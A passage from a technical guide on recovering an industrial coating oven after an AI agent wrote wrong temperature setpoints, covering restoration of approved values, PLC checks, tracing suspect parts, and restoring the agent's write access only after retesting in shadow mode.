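The previous value isn't always a good one. Industrial-AIOps records the old value before a write so that someone can reverse it later. If the agent has wrongly moved the oven from 180 to 182 and then to 184 °C, reversing the last write only brings it back to 182 °C. The plant should instead restore an approved set of values for the coating in use:

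1. Check which coating is on the belt and look up its approved temperature and speed.
2. Set the temperature at the panel. If the oven has been running cool, let it warm up before speeding up the belt.
3. Read both setpoints and the line mode back from the PLC.
4. Compare the PLC program with its approved copy, and have the safety staff check the trip limit at the protective equipment.
5. Watch the measured temperature until it settles.

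If the program has changed, the plant may have to stop the line to load the backup.

The plant can also use the log to identify which parts to inspect. If the wrong setting began at 01:55 and the operator corrected it at 02:40, 90 m of belt has carried suspect parts out of the oven, and another 20 m is still inside. The agent should get its write access back only after someone has found the cause and the corrected system has passed the tests again, including a period in shadow mode.
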